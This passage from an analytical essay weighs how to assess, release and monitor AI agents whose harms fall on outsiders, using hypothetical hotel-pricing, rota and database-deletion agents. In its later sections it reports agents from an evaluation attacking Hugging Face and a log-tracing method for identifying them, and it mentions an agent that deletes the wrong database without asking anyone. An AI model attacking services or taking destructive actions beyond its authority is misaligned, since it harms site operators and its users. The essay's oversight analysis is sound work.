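The 80 and 10 per cent figures are assumptions that would be hard to verify. Even if the developers eventually identified all 20 harmful tasks, a screen that caught 16 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The hypothetical firm, with 40 tasks, would expect fewer than one harmful task on its list, so on its own it could learn almost nothing about the screen's accuracy. It would have to pool its results with those of other developers, including results for tasks that turned out to be harmless.

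### Judging old predictions with hindsight

An assessor could test a rubric without waiting for new outcomes by applying it to past automation of rents, petrol prices, staff rotas and traffic, where the outcomes are known. Hindsight bias can distort this test, because people who know how something ended tend to find it more predictable than it was. For example, the 1992 airline fares case looks like an obvious warning about YieldStar to anyone who has read the later research on rents. But in 2005 it was one of many precedents a developer might have looked up, and most of the others would not have helped predict the software's effects.

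The choice of cases makes this worse. They are well known because they did harm, so they can show whether a rubric misses harmful tasks but not whether it also flags harmless ones, and a rubric that flags every task would catch all of them.

A fairer test would rely only on information available at the time. Researchers could take, for instance, 30 kinds of business software sold in 2005, describe each one from that year's documents, and remove the product names. The list would include rent-setting programs as well as payroll, stock control and other programs that caused no known harm to outsiders. Assessors who did not recognise the products would score them all, and the researchers would count misses and false alarms.

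Language models are poor subjects for this test, even when their answers are consistent. A recent model's training data probably includes coverage of the RealPage lawsuits, so the model may recognise the software from a description that leaves out its name. Its score could then reflect recall of the outcome rather than an ability to predict it. Researchers can avoid this problem only by using tasks whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended, which leaves very few cases.

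Records from the time can also show that someone foresaw a problem. In one of the projects that Culhane audited, the Environmental Protection Agency predicted an effect that the Army Corps of Engineers flatly denied, and the effect then occurred. Such a record is much stronger evidence that an effect was foreseeable than an expert's opinion ten years later. But a fair count would also include warnings about effects that never occurred.

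A bad outcome doesn't prove that the prediction was bad, either. If an assessor gives each of 50 tasks a 20 per cent chance of serious harm, about ten should cause it. If 25 do, the estimates were too low. Auditors could not run this check on the American impact statements, which almost never gave a numerical probability. The hypothetical firm could make the check possible by recording a probability beside each label before release.

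## Setting release conditions and revising the label

The hypothetical firm now has two labels for each task, one for immediate harm and one for effects on outsiders, and must decide what to release. For most tasks, a conditional release makes more sense than releasing the task everywhere or not at all.

### Options between release and refusal

The right condition depends on how the harm arises.

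| Condition | Source of harm it addresses | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on volume | Failure, joint effects | A bug-finding agent sends each project one report a week | Other developers' agents send reports too |
| Cap on adoption share | Joint effects | The pricing agent serves at most half of a town's rooms | The firm cannot count rivals' agents |
| Limit on shared data | Joint effects | The pricing agent never reads rival hotels' bookings | Agents can still react to public prices |
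| Deliberate variety | Joint effects, where agents choose alike | A navigation agent spreads drivers over several routes | Some users get a slower route |
| Limits in the design | Cost shifting | The rota agent cannot move a shift at short notice | Customers may prefer a product without them |
| Staged release by region | All three, by revealing them sooner | The pricing agent starts in ten towns | Slow harm may not appear before the next stage |
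| Notice to affected groups | Failure, cost shifting | Staff learn that an agent drafts the rota and how to object | It does little for people who cannot refuse |

Capping adoption would barely help shop staff, whose shifts would be just as short if only their shop used the agent. Notice would do little for hotel guests, who could not tell from it whether 120 is a competitive price. Some of these conditions have precedents. The RealPage settlement limits shared data, and warning only some of the agents kept traffic moving in the two-road experiment.

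The firm should build its conditions into the software where it can. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes linked markets where agents trade with each other, and argues that developers need guardrails beforehand because agents make thousands of decisions in an instant. For example, a sign-up page that stops accepting hotels once a town reaches its cap is more reliable than a policy a sales manager has to remember.

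### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

Companies usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the new version and the other half keep the old one. The comparison works only if the change does not affect the users who keep the old version.

Suppose eight hotels in a town each charge 90, and the firm gives its agent to four of them. Those four raise their prices to 100. The other four now face weaker competition and raise theirs to 98. An A/B test would put the agent's effect at 2, the difference between the two groups. Comparing the town with a similar one where no hotel has the agent and rooms still cost 90 would show that prices rose by 10 at the hotels with the agent and by 8 at the others. If all the hotels are the same size, the average guest pays 9 more.

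An A/B test can also exaggerate an effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Airbnb with two experiments run side by side, both of which charged some hosts a higher fee. The first randomized the fee for each listing separately in a quarter of the clusters of similar listings, while the second charged every listing in a cluster the same fee in the rest.

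When fees were randomised by listing, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When whole clusters of listings shared a fee, the estimated reduction was about 20 per cent smaller, at roughly 0.28. Randomising by listing probably exaggerated the effect because guests who avoided a listing with the higher fee booked a similar one in the control group, which widened the gap between the groups. Holtz and colleagues consider 20 per cent a minimum for this exaggeration because listings in different clusters still compete.

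The bias could be in the opposite direction for pricing agents. Only 13 per cent of Airbnb hosts searched their own area for specific dates in a month, so few seem to have watched their competitors closely. Pricing agents may check rivals' prices every night and raise their own when rivals do, which would hide the effect, as in the town with eight hotels.

### Trials of whole towns and whole weeks

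The remedy is to randomise whole markets. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) did this for job counselling for young graduates in 235 French labour markets, and also varied the share of people treated. A first draw decided whether 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers in each market would be offered help, and a second draw decided which ones.

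J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports the programme's results in *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*. After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found a long-term job than people in the same area without one. But people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have found a long-term job than job seekers in areas without the programme. The net gain for people with an offer was therefore only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The losses among people without an offer were greatest where jobs were scarcest, reaching 7.7 points in extremely competitive markets.

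The hypothetical firm could copy this design by randomly assigning each town a maximum share of rooms that its agent may price. The drawback is low precision, because each town counts as roughly one observation, however many hotels it has. If average prices in similar towns have a standard deviation of 6, comparing ten towns with ten others measures the effect to within about 5. That would be enough to detect a rise of 9, but detecting a rise of 3 would take about forty towns in each group.

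A firm with few towns can randomise time periods instead. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes experiments in which the whole system gets either the new version or the old one in each block of time. A navigation company could turn on a shortcut for a whole city on randomly chosen days, since most of one day's traffic has cleared by the next morning.

Hotels suit this method less well, because guests often look at rooms several times over days or weeks before they book. Some of the effect of an "on" week would carry over into the next "off" week. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) proves that, with this kind of carryover, the error of a simple switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many periods, compared with four times in a standard experiment.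 Discarding the data just after each switch helps considerably, but if the carryover lasts two weeks and each block lasts four, the firm loses half its data.

The firm also has to know how long the carryover lasts. According to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), telling two candidate lengths apart can take an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carryover. For a two-week carryover, that is nearly four years, so randomising by town is the better choice for hotel prices.

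### Collingridge's dilemma

By the time a trial produces results, some customers will already depend on the agent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

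Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems of leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see the harm, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

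Collingridge concluded that developers should stop relying on prediction and make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling list related advice, such as keeping alternatives available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

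The hypothetical firm can switch off its pricing agent in minutes, but a hotel that has dismissed the person who used to set its prices cannot go back so quickly. The firm could therefore offer monthly contracts and ask each hotel to keep its old pricing rules in working order. It could also, in principle, refund an overcharged guest, but some harm, such as a shop worker's year of poor sleep, would still be irreversible.

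Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that a developer who cannot predict any of its effects cannot know how much to spend on this. Croy argues that, in practice, the effects of most technologies are partly predictable. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908. The hotel-pricing agent is more like the electric car, because economists have already studied similar software for setting rents and petrol prices.

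According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their economic and social lives. A pilot with one hotel per town would therefore reveal nothing about joint effects, although it would be easy to reverse. The firm should instead allow high adoption in a few test towns and keep it low elsewhere. Guests in the test towns might be overcharged, so the trial should be short and end early if prices rise beyond a preset limit.

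### What deployers can see after release

AI laboratories have begun to publish studies of how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the actions that customers' agents took through the company's public interface. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible.

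These figures mostly concern immediate harm. A hotel's price change would count as reversible, no matter how much guests paid before it was undone. Claude, which did the scoring, rated automated cryptocurrency trading 2.2 out of 10 for risk. That score may be fair for one trade, but it does not cover the effect of thousands of agents selling at once.

Anthropic also acknowledges large gaps in what it can observe. It cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, tell whether a trade really went through, or see agents that run on other companies' models.

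Public data cover more agent use, but in less detail. *How are AI agents used?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tracked downloads of agent tools and found that the share of use involving tools that change something, such as sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent in 16 months. The study was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. Such data can give early warning. For example, an unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. But the study's data do not cover private tools or show whether anyone uses a tool after downloading it.

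The hypothetical firm would know much more about its own agent, including how many rooms it prices in each town and how often clerks override it. The firm could also collect rivals' public prices and compare towns with and without the agent, but it would not know what software the other hotels use.

People harmed by an agent often see even less. *Who Owns This Agent?* explains that the affected website's operator sees the unwanted requests, while the company that hosts the model has the account records but does not know which of its many sessions sent them. In 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by agents but could not tell from the traffic that they came from an OpenAI evaluation. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

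The paper proposes that an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the model's host to search its logs from a narrow period for that phrase. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model themselves, because no outside company has logs to search. It is also designed for cases with one culprit, so it would not help a hotel guest who already knows who sent the bill but lacks evidence that prices across the town are too high.

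### When to reassess a label

A reassessment trigger is a change, specified in advance, that requires the firm to classify a task again. A calendar date alone is a poor trigger because adoption can grow fast. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, send email and book travel, on 8 September 2026 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents by 21 October.

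That is an average of over 230,000 a day. At that rate, a label based on fewer than a million users would have expired within five days, and a review after three months would have come when there were about 21 million users. According to Osmonbekov, Meta had to arrange higher credit limits with the payment company Stripe in the first week because purchases exceeded its expectations.

Muse's ten million accounts are not a large share of any particular market, and only a quarter of the people who set it up use it daily. But shopping is its most common use, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. An assessor who had labelled Muse a free assistant for consumers would need to ask whether the fees might influence which shops it recommends.

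For the hypothetical firm, reasonable triggers would include:

- **Adoption:** similar agents price 30 per cent of a town's rooms.
- **Design:** the firm changes the underlying model, the agent's goal or the data it reads.
- **Use:** a customer edits the instructions or gives the agent a new job.
- **Market:** two suppliers of pricing software merge, as RealPage and its main competitor did.
- **Outcomes:** prices, empty rooms or staff notice periods move past a limit.
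- **Time:** a year passes without any other trigger.

The adoption trigger has to come well before the cap, because a review takes time. If the cap is 50 per cent, adoption grows by 5 percentage points a month, a review takes three months and contracts take one month to end, the trigger should be

50 − 5 × (3 + 1) = 30 per cent.

If adoption grew twice as fast, the trigger would have to be 10 per cent.

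### Who has a reason to act

A firm that followed these rules would lose sales to protect people who are not its customers, and its rivals could sign up the hotels it turned away. Its cap might also protect no one, because several companies could each stay below 50 per cent of a town's rooms but together exceed that share.

The companies could solve this by pooling their figures, although competition law may limit how far rivals can share customer lists and sales plans. An independent body could collect each company's room count and announce only whether the town's total had passed the limit.

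**Liability** would make a company pay for harm it causes. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes shifting responsibility from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. The idea comes from British law on self-driving vehicles, which holds the developer responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. This approach suits cases where an agent deletes the wrong database without asking anyone. Autonomy is a weaker guide when a task puts burdens on other people, since a rota can harm staff even if a manager approves every shift.

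Liability works worst for joint effects. Soder and colleagues note that harm is hard to prove when it is visible only over time or at scale, and hard to assign when many companies are involved. If five hotels' agents keep prices high, each hotel could argue that removing its own agent would have changed little. A single guest who overpaid by 30 has no reason to sue, though a group of guests might sue together, as renters did.

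Soder and colleagues suggest using **insurance** to compensate victims promptly, with insurers then recovering the money from whoever was responsible. Insurers would also have a reason to demand precautions. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues based on 1,000 real coding runs, intervening when an agent's record looked risky cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent.

Xu and colleagues show that insuring more customers does not remove the risk of a shared failure. Suppose each customer loses $100 in a normal year and $10,100 in a year when a faulty model update affects everyone, which happens one year in a hundred. The expected loss is $200 per customer. Even with a million customers, the insurer would owe about fifty times the expected loss in the bad year. To handle such losses, insurers need reinsurance, a public backstop or limits on cover. This insurance would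 also leave out hotel guests.

Model developers could affect many products at once, for example by forbidding customers to build pricing agents that read competitors' private data. However, a customer who disliked the rule could switch to another developer's model, and no developer can see the whole market.

Regulators are better placed to deal with joint effects because they can require figures from every supplier and apply the same cap to all of them. But they act slowly. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules by more than a year, while Muse reached 10 million accounts in six weeks. Until regulators can act faster, the firm's own triggers are an imperfect substitute.

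### What delay costs

Holding back a useful agent also harms people. Suppose 2,000 hotels in 100 towns want the pricing agent, and it would save each 20 a night in staff time. Delaying it everywhere would cost the hotels 40,000 a night. In five of the towns, the agent would price more than half of the rooms, and the firm estimates a 20 per cent chance that guests there would overpay by 30,000 a night in total. The expected overcharge is 6,000 a night, much less than the cost of the delay.

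A cap is far cheaper, costing 100 a night if it excludes one hotel in each of the five towns. If it works, it prevents the same overcharge. Much of the 6,000 would be a transfer from guests to hotels rather than a loss to society. This further weakens the case for a general delay, but a cap this cheap would probably still be worthwhile.

The balance shifts if the harm could appear everywhere at once or would be hard to undo. Urgency also matters, and Croy argues that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short. For example, delaying a bug-finding agent leaves flaws open to attackers who have similar tools, so limiting the number of reports would usually be better.

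### Conditions for the three tasks

The firm could release its three agents on these terms:

| | Deleting test databases | Drafting shop rotas | Setting hotel prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Everywhere | Everywhere, with fixed limits | By town, with adoption shares drawn at random |
| Main conditions | Backups, human approval, no customer records | Two weeks' notice, no on-call shifts, a simple way to repeat a good rota | No private data from rivals, a cap of half the town's rooms outside the test towns, monthly contracts |
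| What the firm monitors | Failed or mistaken deletions | Notice, short rests, changes in weekly hours | Prices and empty rooms, compared with towns without the agent |
| When it reassesses | The agent gains access to live systems or customer data | A retailer asks to remove a limit, or hours become less steady | Similar agents reach 30 per cent of rooms, or the model or data change |

The deletion agent needs no condition for outsiders beyond the ban on customer records. Its other safeguards protect the customer.

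The firm should not let retailers switch off the notice period for rotas, even though some will then buy another product. An exception could cover shifts that staff volunteer for or swap among themselves. The firm should also tell staff what the agent does and give them a way to report problems, because a manager whose labour costs are falling may not report them.

The label for pricing is the least certain. The cap of half the rooms is reliable only if the simulated town is accurate, so the firm should replace the cap once the trial produces real prices. If the firm cannot find out how many rooms its rivals' agents price in a town, it should survey the hotels there before signing up more than a few of them.
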